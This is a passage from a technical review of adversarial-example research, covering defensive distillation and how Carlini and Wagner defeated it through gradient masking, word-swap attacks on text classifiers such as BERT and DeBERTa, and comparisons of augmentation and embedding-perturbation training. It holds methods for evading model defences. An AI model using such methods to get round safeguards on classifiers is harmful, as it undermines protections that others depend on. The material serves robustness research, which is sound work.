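Papernot and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their attack used gradients to pick a few pixels and changed each by a large amount. It aimed at a particular wrong class and could alter at most 112 pixel values. They took 100 images from each collection and tried to turn each one into all nine wrong classes, which makes 900 attempts per network. The table gives the share that succeeded:

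| Training | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation had little effect on clean accuracy. At $T$ = 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR10, and neither network lost more than 1.37 points at any temperature. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) also tested the defense against the fast gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues. On MNIST, distillation at $T$ = 100 cut that attack's success rate from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

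Papernot and colleagues attributed the protection to the teacher's knowledge of how classes resemble each other. To check this, they trained a network on labels that gave 0.9 to the correct class and the same small value to every other class, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. However, the attack also succeeded 91% of the time on MNIST when the network was trained on the teacher's own probabilities at $T$ = 1. The protection appears only as the temperature rises, which suggests that it comes from the temperature and not from the information in the labels.

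They also gave a mathematical argument. For two classes, let $\Delta$ be the gap between the logits and $p$ the probability of the leading class. The effect of an input $x$ on that probability is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{T}\; p\,(1-p)\; \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial x} .$$

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes this gradient smaller. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that training at a high temperature would build the low sensitivity into the weights, so that it would remain when the temperature returned to $T$ = 1. Their measurements seemed to support this. The average gradient was larger than 0.001 for 4,763 of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images without distillation, but for only 172 after distillation at $T$ = 100. After distillation, it was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 images. They argued that the defence "does not start an arms race between defenders and attackers",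 because it was unclear how an attacker who knew about it could adapt.

### Why the gradients vanish

The argument assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. To give the correct class 95% at $T$ = 20, a network needs a gap of 60 between its logits, instead of the 3 it would need at $T$ = 1, so it learns logits such as 80 and 20. Step 4 removes the division by 20 but leaves the gap at 60, so the probability of the wrong class falls to about $10^{-26}$.

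A softmax in this state is saturated. The factor $p(1-p)$ in the formula drops from 0.045 to about $10^{-26}$. The gap now responds 20 times as strongly to the input as in a network trained at $T$ = 1, but the gradient is smaller by a factor of more than $10^{23}$. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent a positive value below about $10^{-45}$, so many of their smallest gradients may have been exactly zero.

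If an attacker replaces a word and this lowers the gap in the ordinary network by 0.5, the probability of the correct class falls from 95.3% to 92.4%, so the attacker knows that the substitution helped. In the distilled network, the same substitution lowers the gap from 60 to 50, but the probability changes by less than $10^{-21}$, so an attacker who watches the probability sees no effect. Six such substitutions still bring either network to a tie between the classes, and a seventh changes the answer.

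Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking. It removes the gradients an attacker would use to find the model's errors, but does not correct the errors themselves.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, July 2016) showed how to recover the gradients. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the MNIST experiment at $T$ = 100, the setting that had been hardest to attack. The absolute values of a network's logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it.

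Large logits had disrupted the original attack in one of two ways, depending on which gradient it used. The published version used the gradients of the logits and treated all changes in the logits as equally important. But raising a class's logit from −100 to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero, while lowering the leading class's logit from 10 to 0 can change the answer. Distillation made this flaw worse. Papernot's team told Carlini and Wagner that against distilled networks they had instead used the gradients of the probabilities, which vanish for the reason given above.

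Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax and took the gradients of the resulting probabilities. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The attacker needs the rescaled network only to find the altered image. That image also fools the original network, because dividing the logits by $T$ doesn't change the predicted class.

Carlini and Wagner's attack made the distilled network put 96.4% of the images in the wrong class the attack was aiming for, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed slightly more pixels, 45 instead of 36.4. Carlini and Wagner note that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks. The comparison still rules out any large benefit from distillation against an attacker who adapts to it.

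### The concession and the revised method

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, acknowledged that attackers could now evade defensive distillation and described two ways to do it. An attacker can train an undefended network on the same task, find adversarial examples for it and submit them to the distilled network, which also misclassifies many of them. An attacker can also search directly for the best perturbation, as Carlini and Wagner did in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Papernot and McDaniel attributed the success of that search to gradient masking.

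Their revised method uses $T$ = 1 throughout instead of a high temperature. The teacher classifies each training image many times with different parts of the network switched off, and the variation in its logits measures its uncertainty. The distilled network has an extra class for outliers, and each label splits the probability between that class and the correct one according to the teacher's uncertainty. With the setting they used, an image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 for the correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class.

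On MNIST, when perturbations were small, the new network classified most altered images correctly or flagged them as outliers. One attack still succeeded within a range of perturbations. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.41% to 97.28%. Attacks through a substitute network worked about as well as direct ones, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on masked gradients. Papernot and McDaniel called this evaluation preliminary, and it covers only handwritten digits.

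### The test on text

Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) were the first to try the method on text, in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*. They used the original, high-temperature version. Their classifier was a neural network with one convolutional layer, which looks at three, four or five words at a time. Each word was represented by a vector of 300 numbers, computed with word2vec.

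The network learned to sort items from the AG news collection into world, entertainment, sports and business, with 16,000 items for training and 1,600 for testing. It also learned to label Amazon film reviews as positive or negative, with 4,000 reviews for training and 400 for testing.

They adapted the attack from Samanta and Mehta (2017), *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*. The attack ranks the words of a text by the gradient and works down the list until the predicted class changes. It deletes adverbs. It replaces any other word with a candidate, unless the word is an adjective and the candidate an adverb, in which case it inserts the candidate before the word. The candidates are WordNet synonyms, common misspellings, and keywords that occur in only one class of the training texts.

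Such changes often damage the text. In one review, the attack replaced "is" with "excels" in "The title screen is all in spanish", and the network's classification changed from bad to good. In a news item, a "debate team" became a "debate eventing". The experiment therefore tests distillation against a mixture of edits, only some of which use near-synonyms.

The table shows the results without distillation and at four temperatures. "Changes" is the number of edits in a successful attack. "Transfer" is the share of texts altered to fool the base model that also fool the network in that row. In the rows without distillation, that network is a retrained copy of the base model.

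| Dataset | Temperature | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Changes, mean | Changes, median | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG news | No distillation | 75.9% | 98.2% | 3.52 | 2 | 36.9% |
| AG news | 10 | 73.3% | 97.6% | 4.47 | 2 | 32.3% |
| AG news | 20 | 72.8% | 98.1% | 4.18 | 2 | 33.1% |
| AG news | 30 | 73.9% | 97.2% | 4.13 | 2 | 32.5% |
| AG news | 40 | 74.4% | 97.8% | 3.94 | 2 | 33.7% |
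| Amazon reviews | No distillation | 88.5% | 98.4% | 14.76 | 3 | 25.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 10 | 79.8% | 96.1% | 19.29 | 4 | 21.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 20 | 82.5% | 96.6% | 18.39 | 4 | 19.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 30 | 79.5% | 97.4% | 18.47 | 4 | 25.3% |
| Amazon reviews | 40 | 78.0% | 96.6% | 17.31 | 4 | 21.1% |

Distillation barely lowered the attack's success rate at any temperature. If the rates count only texts that the network classified correctly beforehand, accuracy under attack rose from about 1.4% on both datasets to at most 2.1% on news and 3.1% on reviews. Distillation also lowered clean accuracy on reviews by 6 to 10.5 points. The largest loss on images was 1.37 points, yet Soll and colleagues call the loss on reviews slight and say that Papernot and colleagues had led them to expect it. Even a loss of 6 points is 24 of the 400 test reviews, which is probably more than chance.

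The attack needed somewhat more changes on average against distilled networks, largely because a few texts required very many. The most common number of changes was one, with or without distillation.

Distillation also did little against texts altered to fool another network. The transfer rate fell by 3 to 5 percentage points in most cases, and on reviews at $T$ = 30 it didn't fall at all. About a third of the altered news items and a fifth or more of the altered reviews still fooled the distilled networks.

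These results come from one small architecture and two tasks. They do not show how a larger network would behave, or how any of these networks would perform against PWWS or TextFooler.

### Does gradient masking explain the failure?

Soll and colleagues suggest that defensive distillation works by masking gradients, and that this hinders attacks that add the gradient to the input. Their attack uses the gradient only to measure each word's importance, so the gradient's exact size hardly matters. They conclude that other defences based on gradient masking might also fail on text.

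If saturation makes every gradient in a text $10^{20}$ times smaller, the most important word still ranks first. The ranking fails only if the gradients become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Even then, an attack that keeps editing until the classifier's prediction changes would often succeed, but it would need more edits.

The explanation doesn't quite fit the attack, because Samanta and Mehta's version also uses the gradient to choose the replacement from the list of candidates. Masking could affect two decisions instead of one, although both depend on comparisons between gradients rather than their absolute size.

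More seriously, these networks may not have had masked gradients at all. Papernot and colleagues trained the teacher at the high temperature, but Soll and colleagues describe training it "as usual" and raising the temperature only to compute the soft labels. In the example with logits of 4 and 1, the soft label at $T$ = 20 is then 54%. A distilled network that matches this label at $T$ = 20 needs a gap of 3 between its logits, the same as the teacher's, rather than 60. At $T$ = 1 it gives 95%, so the softmax isn't saturated.

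Soll and colleagues also mixed in the ordinary labels, which made up 10% of the loss. If that part also used $T$ = 20, the best gap in the example rises to about 6.8 and the probability at $T$ = 1 to 99.9%. This is more confident than the teacher but far from the $10^{-26}$ of the original method.

The number of changes also suggests that masking did not occur. With masking, higher temperatures should have made the attack harder, as they did on images, but on both datasets the mean number of changes was highest at $T$ = 10 and lowest at $T$ = 40. Soll and colleagues give no logits or gradients for their networks, so whether masking occurred remains open. Their experiment shows that the variant they trained doesn't protect a text classifier, but it is weaker evidence about the procedure of Papernot and colleagues.

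### Temperature without distillation on transformers

There appears to be no published test of defensive distillation on transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The closest work is Raina, Tan and colleagues' *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which studies the effect of temperature alone, without a teacher or soft labels.

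The test on text used a DeBERTa classifier of short film reviews, with its logits divided by a temperature far below 1. This pushes the probability of each predicted class close to 1, as the return to $T$ = 1 does in defensive distillation, but does not change the predictions. The classifier was then attacked with TextFooler and PWWS, which use its output scores to choose word substitutions.

To undo the effect, they let the attacker choose a new temperature. The attacker needs the logits and a set of labelled texts, and picks the temperature that gives the lowest loss on those texts. The attack runs on the rescaled network, and the attacker then submits the altered texts to the original. The last column but one and the last column give accuracy under each attack:

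| Network | Attacker rescales logits | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | 88.96% | 17.82% | 20.42% |
| Base model made overconfident | No | 88.96% | 54.35% | 59.29% |
| Base model made overconfident | Yes | 88.96% | 17.82% | 20.45% |

The apparent gain of more than 36 points disappears completely. This also shows that Soll and colleagues' suggestion is too simple. Masking can seriously disrupt an attack that only ranks words, because ranking them depends on differences large enough to measure.

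A network can become overconfident by accident. Raina and colleagues found that gradient normalisation, which rescales every weight update to a fixed length, was enough to cause this. A DeBERTa classifier trained with this setting on PGD-perturbed embeddings kept 58.02% accuracy under TextFooler. When the attacker rescaled the logits, accuracy fell to 17.73%, about the same as the base model's. A high score for embedding-perturbation training is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenters checked the network's confidence.

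Raina and colleagues found a smaller gain that remained after the logits were rescaled. They trained DeBERTa on ordinary labels with the softmax at $T$ = 200, which resembles step 1 of defensive distillation but omits the later steps. When both networks used gradient normalisation and both attacks used rescaled logits, accuracy rose from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler and from 21.36% to 31.49% under PWWS. Clean accuracy fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. The gain peaked at similar temperatures for all four attacks tested, and accuracy fell at extremely high temperatures.

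Raina and colleagues suggest that the high temperature pushes the logits of different classes further apart, so an attacker has to shift them more to change the prediction, but they leave a rigorous explanation to future work. A wider gap can't be the whole reason. If all logits grow by the same factor, each substitution changes the gap by that factor too, and the attacker needs the same number of substitutions, as in the example of the six swaps. The training must also change how much individual words affect the gap relative to its size.

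## The case that small perturbations leave word swaps uncovered

Embedding-perturbation training prepares a classifier for shifts in its word embeddings up to a norm bound ε. A word swap also shifts the embeddings, but an attacker picks the replacement from a list of synonyms and does not have to respect ε. *SemRoDe* (2024), which proposes a rival defence, argues that attackers can therefore easily exceed the bound. The training also shifts every word's embedding slightly, while an attacker shifts only a few, by a large amount.

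Adversarial data augmentation avoids this problem by training on real word swaps, but an attacker can choose from far more altered texts than anyone could add to a training set.

### How far a swap moves the input

The training treats a text as one long vector, made by joining the embeddings of all its words. Suppose an attacker replaces the words at a set of positions $M$, and the replacement at position $i$ has the embedding $v'_i$. The long vector then moves by a distance of

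$$\sqrt{\sum_{i \in M} \lVert v'_i - v_i \rVert^2} .$$

The training covers the altered text only if this distance is at most ε.

In the earlier two-word example, the worst shift within the bound of 0.3 lowered the gap between the logits from 1.5 to 0.6. "Terrible" had the embedding (0.5, −0.2), and suppose "horrific" has the embedding (0.2, 0.2). Replacing "terrible" with "horrific" moves the text by 0.5 and lowers the gap to 0.1, which is worse than anything the network was trained on.

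The distances are much larger in a real classifier. In the film-review classifier of Miyato and colleagues, the bound of 5, spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, lets each word move by only 0.32. Each of the 256 entries of a normalised embedding has a variance of 1, so each entry of the difference between two words drawn independently from the training texts has a variance of 2. The typical distance between the words is then √(2 × 256), or about 23, which is 70 times the 0.32 shift.

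The factor of 70 exaggerates the problem for two reasons. The bound applies to the text as a whole, so most of the perturbation can fall on one or two words with large gradients. Attackers also choose near-synonyms, which should lie closer together than two random words. Training can therefore cover a single swap only if the synonym lies within a distance of 5 from the original word.

Two vectors of length 16, the typical length here, are $16\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$ apart, so a distance of 5 corresponds to a cosine distance of 0.05. Miyato and colleagues measured the cosine distances from "great" to its 15 nearest neighbours. They ranged from 0.244 to 0.399 in the base model and the model trained with random shifts, and from 0.159 to 0.331 after adversarial or virtual adversarial training. At length 16, these distances are about 11 to 14 and 9 to 13. Even after either kind of adversarial training,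 the closest neighbour was nearly twice as far away as the bound of 5. This is only one word, and the conversion assumes that the vectors for "great" and its neighbours have the typical length.

Swapping several words moves the text further than swapping one. PWWS replaced 3.81% of the words in film reviews, or about nine words in a 239-word review. If each swap has length 9, nine of them move the text by 9 × √9 = 27, more than five times the bound.

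### Distances in other embeddings

Attackers also limit the distance between a word and its replacement, but they measure it in their own vectors. Alzantot and colleagues accepted only words within 0.5 of the original in counter-fitted GloVe vectors. These vectors usually have length 1, so a distance of 0.5 means a cosine of 0.875, by the conversion in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). If the same two words had the same angle between them in the embeddings of Miyato and colleagues' classifier, they would be 8 apart, again beyond the bound. They could also be much further apart, because the classifier's embeddings are independent of the attacker's vectors.

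There are few measurements of word distance in the classifiers' own embeddings. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) gives the average distance between words before training as 8.54 for GloVe vectors and 1.48 for BERT. These averages cover words in general, and synonyms are presumably closer together. There seems to be no published average for synonyms in an ordinary classifier, so the most important number in the argument is still a rough estimate.

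The gap between a perturbation and a word swap looks smaller for BERT than for the film-review classifier. *SemRoDe* gives 0.5 as the usual size of a perturbation in adversarial training and calls this small compared with a swap. However, 0.5 is a third of the average distance between two words in BERT. If the training applied the whole perturbation to one word, it would reach any synonym closer than that.

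Measured distances between word embeddings show that very small perturbation bounds can exclude every word swap. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens (words and pieces of words) in a very small version of BERT to its nearest neighbour, where distance is the largest change in any single entry of the embedding. The median was 0.106, and the closest pair was 0.030 apart. Every swap therefore changes at least one entry by 0.030 or more, so the bounds of 0.001 and 0.002 used in that work exclude them all. The work's goal is to verify a network's behaviour under continuous perturbations, and it makes no claim about swaps.

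*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) describes a related check on six tasks. After a single gradient step with ε = 0.1, the perturbed vectors still had a higher cosine similarity to the embeddings of their original tokens than to those of any other tokens.

### What the distances leave open

These measurements show that the altered texts lie outside the bound within which training tries to protect the classifier, but the classifier may still label them correctly. Training makes a network less sensitive in the directions that most increase its errors, which can also help against longer shifts in the same directions. A swap may also move the input in a harmless direction.

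The distances between word embeddings also change during training. In Miyato and colleagues' experiment, training moved the neighbours of "great" closer to it and moved "good" and "bad" apart. Training can therefore shorten some swaps, though in this example not enough for small perturbations to cover them.

The geometry also doesn't require a small ε. Miyato and colleagues tuned this bound for accuracy on ordinary texts. A defender concerned about word swaps can try a larger ε, but would have to attack networks trained with it to find out whether it works.

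In *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) left embedding-perturbation training out of their comparison of defences because its developers had not intended it as a defence. They were right about the developers' aim, but that aim is not evidence of how the trained networks behave under attack.

### Too many altered texts to add

To augment a training set, a defender attacks a trained model, adds the texts that fool it with their correct labels, and trains again. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, argue that this can't produce nearly enough texts, because the possible substitutions for each word multiply into too many combinations.

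In the earlier news item of 44 words with 50 candidates each, an attacker held to the 30% limit can change 13 words. The number of ways to do so is

$$\binom{44}{13} \times 50^{13} \approx 5.2 \times 10^{10} \times 1.2 \times 10^{22} \approx 6 \times 10^{32} .$$

With eight candidates per word, the number Alzantot and colleagues started from, there are still about 3 × 10²² possible altered texts. Checks on grammar and meaning rule out many of them, but the defender usually adds only one altered version per text, and only for some texts.

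Making these versions is slow. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues took an average of 43.5 seconds per film review when it succeeded. At that rate, altering each of the 25,000 IMDB training reviews once would take nearly 13 days on one graphics processor. The altered texts also go out of date, because they were chosen to exploit the base model's errors and the retrained network makes different ones. *S-GBT* (2026) still lists the computation needed for the search as a drawback of the method, which it calls "adversarial training".

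The large number of possible swap combinations doesn't by itself show that augmentation fails. The number of possible 44-word news items is also enormous, yet networks trained on 120,000 of them classify more than 90% of new ones correctly. A network doesn't need to see every combination of swaps if it can learn from a few examples that "horrific" means much the same as "terrible". A vocabulary of 50,000 words with eight synonyms each contains at most 400,000 such pairs, a manageable number. Whether augmentation works therefore depends on how well the network generalises from the swaps it has seen.

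### Two experiments cited as failures

Two experiments are often cited as evidence that adversarial training fails on text. Both tested augmentation, although both papers cite image studies in which researchers perturbed the input directly.

Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial reviews from the IMDB training set by attacking their LSTM. They added these to the 25,000 originals and trained a new network from scratch. The new network classified almost 100% of the added reviews correctly, but it was no more robust than the original network on the test set. They attributed the lack of improvement to the diversity of the altered texts their attack produces.

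Alzantot and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and reported no success rate for the attack on the new network. The near-perfect score on the added reviews shows only that the network had learned its own training texts. The added reviews made up about 4% of the new training set and were generated only once. The image-training method they cite creates a new perturbation for every image at every step, so the experiment is weak evidence about that method.

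The second experiment is larger. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) compared augmentation with their own defence, which gives synonyms a shared code. For augmentation, they used PWWS to generate adversarial texts equal to 10% of each training set, added them and retrained. They then attacked each network with PWWS, the genetic attack and the greedy search attack of Kuleshov and colleagues, which at each step makes the swap that most lowers the probability of the correct class. The attacks used 200 texts that the network had classified correctly and took their synonyms from counter-fitted vectors.

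Each cell below shows the percentage accuracy of the base model, then the percentage accuracy after augmentation. Yahoo! Answers is a collection of questions and answers on ten topics. A bidirectional LSTM reads text in both directions.

| Dataset and network | Clean | Greedy search | PWWS | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 88.7 → 89.1 | 13.3 → 16.9 | 4.4 → 5.3 | 7.1 → 10.7 |
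| IMDB, LSTM | 87.3 → 89.6 | 8.3 → 21.1 | 2.2 → 3.6 | 2.6 → 9.0 |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 88.2 → 90.3 | 7.9 → 20.8 | 1.8 → 3.2 | 1.8 → 7.2 |
| IMDB, BERT | 92.3 → 92.5 | 24.5 → 34.4 | 40.7 → 52.2 | 40.7 → 57.4 |
| AG news, convolutional | 92.3 → 92.2 | 45.5 → 55.5 | 37.5 → 52.0 | 36.0 → 48.0 |
| AG news, LSTM | 92.6 → 92.8 | 35.0 → 58.5 | 30.0 → 56.0 | 29.0 → 54.0 |
| AG news, bidirectional LSTM | 92.5 → 92.5 | 40.0 → 55.5 | 29.0 → 53.5 | 30.5 → 49.5 |
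| AG news, BERT | 94.6 → 94.7 | 66.5 → 74.0 | 68.0 → 78.0 | 58.5 → 71.5 |
| Yahoo, convolutional | 68.4 → 69.3 | 19.6 → 20.8 | 10.3 → 12.5 | 13.7 → 16.6 |
| Yahoo, LSTM | 71.6 → 71.7 | 27.6 → 30.5 | 21.1 → 22.9 | 15.8 → 17.9 |
| Yahoo, bidirectional LSTM | 72.3 → 72.8 | 24.6 → 30.9 | 17.3 → 20.0 | 13.0 → 16.0 |
| Yahoo, BERT | 77.7 → 76.5 | 31.3 → 41.8 | 34.3 → 47.5 | 15.7 → 33.5 |

Wang, Jin and colleagues conclude that augmentation cannot defend effectively against these attacks, citing the older networks' results on IMDB and Yahoo. The convolutional network's gain against PWWS on IMDB is 0.9 points, or about two of the 200 texts. But accuracy under attack rose in all 36 comparisons. BERT gained between 7.5 and 17.8 points on every dataset, and the older networks gained between 10 and 26 points on AG news. With 200 texts, chance can easily produce a difference of five points, but is very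 unlikely to produce one of 20. Augmentation also did almost no harm to accuracy on ordinary texts, which rose in nine of the twelve cases.

### Does the number of added texts explain the gains?

Wang, Jin and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because augmentation needs very many adversarial texts. Their own results fit that explanation poorly. Ten per cent of the training set is 2,500 texts for IMDB, 12,000 for AG news and 140,000 for Yahoo. Against PWWS, the convolutional network gained 14.5 points on AG news but only 2.2 on Yahoo, which had more than ten times as many added texts. BERT gained far more against PWWS than the older networks did on IMDB and Yahoo, from the same proportion of added texts. It probably generalises better from one swap to another because pretraining has already taught it much about which words are alike.

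Wang, Yang and colleagues put more weight on timing, and argue that the defender must generate altered texts against the current network throughout training. They built an attack for this purpose that ran about 20 times as fast as earlier ones. Yang and colleagues later tested a convolutional network trained this way on IMDB. It kept 63.6% accuracy under PWWS, compared with 0.6% for the base model. This is good evidence that a large, continually renewed supply of altered texts can help. However, the method also penalises differences between the logits for the original and altered texts, so the supply may not account for the whole gain.

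In the *SemRoDe* experiments with BERT on short film reviews, however, making new adversarial texts in every epoch (one pass through the training set) brought no significant improvement over making one set at the start. *SemRoDe* also trains the network to make its internal representations of original and altered texts more similar, which may help it learn more from a fixed set.

### Gains measured on stored texts

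Ren and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about augmentation. They used PWWS to generate up to 4,000 adversarial texts from the IMDB training set and added them to the training data of a convolutional network. The network became more accurate on ordinary test reviews and on adversarial reviews made by several attacks, and its accuracy on the adversarial reviews kept rising as they added more texts. They show the results in a chart without stating the figures.

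Wang, Jin and colleagues tried nearly the same combination of network, dataset and attack and found a gain of 0.9 points. A likely reason for the disagreement is how Ren and colleagues measured robustness. Si and colleagues list Ren and colleagues' study among those that attacked the original network once, stored the altered texts and tested every later network on them. Some papers don't state whether they used stored or fresh texts, so Si and colleagues had to email authors to find out.

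Si and colleagues retrained BERT on IMDB without any defence, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Accuracy on PWWS texts made against the first network rose from 23.36% to 69.88%. When they ran PWWS again on the retrained network, accuracy was 25.61%. Researchers who test a defence only on texts made against an earlier network could therefore credit it with more than 40 points that come from retraining alone.

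The same contrast appears in Wang, Jin and colleagues' experiment with augmented networks. On AG news, their augmented convolutional network correctly classified 86.5% of the stored PWWS texts made against the base model, but only 52.0% under a fresh attack. The base model scored 37.5%, so the gain from augmentation appears to be 49 points on the stored texts but is only 14.5 under a fresh attack.

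Ren and colleagues found that accuracy continued to rise with the number of added texts. Retraining doesn't fully explain this, because it would make accuracy jump as soon as the network changed. The network did learn something from the added texts, but the experiment can't show how much of that learning would survive a fresh attack.

Si and colleagues also tested augmentation with fresh attacks. For each attack, they added adversarial texts made by the same attack to the training data. The table shows accuracy under attack before and after augmentation. SST-2 contains short film reviews.

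| Network and dataset | PWWS | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 14.83% → 27.18% | 2.97% → 9.01% |
| BERT, IMDB | 24.18% → 25.82% | 1.64% → 3.07% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 28.39% → 25.26% | 5.44% → 9.67% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 28.07% → 24.80% | 6.35% → 12.50% |
| RoBERTa, AG news | 47.50% → 66.97% | 25.53% → 44.61% |

The random seed affects fresh attacks too, but much less. Undefended RoBERTa networks trained on IMDB with three different seeds scored 15.98%, 17.21% and 27.46% under PWWS. Changes of a few points in the table therefore mean little, but the gains of 19 points on AG news are probably real. Wang, Jin and colleagues also found large gains on AG news. AG news items are short, which gives an attacker fewer words to change, but length can't fully explain the gains, since RoBERTa gained little on SST-2, whose reviews are even shorter.

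For BERT on IMDB, the gain against PWWS was 11.5 points in one study and 1.6 in the other. The studies used different test reviews, and their base models already differed by more than 16 points under the attack.

Si and colleagues then tried to cover more of the possible texts by mixing. They averaged the internal representations and labels of pairs of training texts in random proportions, and also trained on the results. Combined with augmentation, one version of this raised BERT's accuracy under PWWS on IMDB from 24.18% to 60.86%. Another version, without any adversarial texts, still raised it to 43.24%. Since that version contains no swaps, covering more of them can't be the reason for its gain. Under TextFooler, a network trained this second way had 0.00% accuracy. Averaged labels also make a network less confident, which may mislead an attack that relies on the output scores, but Si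 and colleagues don't report a test of this.

### What "failure" can mean

Whether augmentation failed in these experiments depends on the standard. If a defended network should do as well under attack as on ordinary texts, augmentation failed everywhere. Even the most robust network in the table of Wang, Jin and colleagues, BERT on AG News, fell from 94.7% to 71.5% accuracy under the genetic attack. Such a loss could be unacceptable for a spam filter facing determined attackers.

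Augmentation often improved on the base model. It came close to failing completely with the older networks on IMDB under PWWS, which classified at most 5.3% of the texts correctly, and with the LSTM of Alzantot and colleagues. These results do not extend to BERT or to short news items, where the same procedure gained 10 points or more against PWWS. None of these experiments tested embedding-perturbation training, so they give no direct evidence about it.

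Accuracy under attack can also understate a defense's benefit, because a text counts as lost however many words the attacker had to change. In Si and colleagues' experiment on IMDB, augmentation raised BERT's accuracy under PWWS by only 1.6 points, but the average share of words replaced rose from 24.1% to 34.5%. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 3.3 points, while the share rose from 37.5% to 49.4%. A review with half of its words replaced is unlikely to read naturally or keep its meaning. Many of these attacks would probably have failed under the 10% limit that Li, Xu and colleagues set for long film reviews.

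## The case that larger perturbations make adversarial training a strong defence

Distances between words suggest that small perturbations don't cover most word swaps, but measuring how much this matters requires attacking a trained network. Li, Xu and colleagues attacked networks trained with four existing kinds of embedding-perturbation training, and all four did better than ordinary BERT. They then tried much larger perturbations, and the resulting method, FreeLB++, ranked first among eleven defences in five of six comparisons.

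### The design of the comparison

Li, Xu and colleagues trained BERT on AG News articles (44 words on average) and IMDB film reviews (208 words on average). They measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and accuracy under attack on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts. With a sample of that size, two defences can easily differ by two or three percentage points by chance.

Each network was tested against TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger. Goyal and colleagues describe TextBugger as finding the most important words and then picking the most damaging of several edits. The edits include inserting, deleting or swapping letters as well as replacing the word with a similar one, so TextBugger does not test word substitution alone.

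The attacks ran under the limits described earlier, including a similarity score of at least 0.84 and changes to at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a review. An attack on an average review could make at most about 10,400 queries. Li, Xu and colleagues chose 50 candidates per word because longer lists barely lowered BERT's accuracy further. They also barred every defence from using the attacker's synonyms. This rule does not disadvantage embedding-perturbation training, since it needs no synonym list.

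Two of the methods are new here. TA-VAT is a token-aware form of virtual adversarial training. InfoBERT adds two penalties based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first table gives percentage accuracy on AG news:

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (BERT) | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
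| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |

The second gives the same measures on IMDB:

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (BERT) | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Data augmentation | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
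| PGD | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

PGD, FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT beat the base model in all 24 comparisons, by between 3.2 and 19.1 points. These gains are hard to reconcile with the view that perturbing embeddings does nothing against word swaps. Miyato and colleagues said their method was not meant as a defence, but the kind of training they introduced does have a defensive effect.

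Whether adversarial training beats data augmentation depends on the dataset. On AG News, augmentation did better than all four methods under TextFooler and TextBugger. On IMDB, PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT did better than augmentation under every attack. Earlier experiments also found that augmentation helps more on news items than on long reviews.

FreeLB++ scored 16 to 23 points higher than FreeLB in five of the six comparisons. The exception was BERT-Attack on AG news, where FreeLB++ scored 41.8% and FreeLB scored 43.9%. Six of the other ten defences scored higher than FreeLB++ in that test. The gap between FreeLB++ and FreeLB could be chance, but FreeLB++ is not a general solution if it gains 20 points under TextFooler and none under BERT-Attack on AG news.

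FreeLB++ also beat the best rival only narrowly in one of the comparisons it won. Under BERT-Attack on IMDB, it scored 39.9% against 38.5% for a defence called SAFER, although Li, Xu and colleagues describe its lead on IMDB as large under all attackers.

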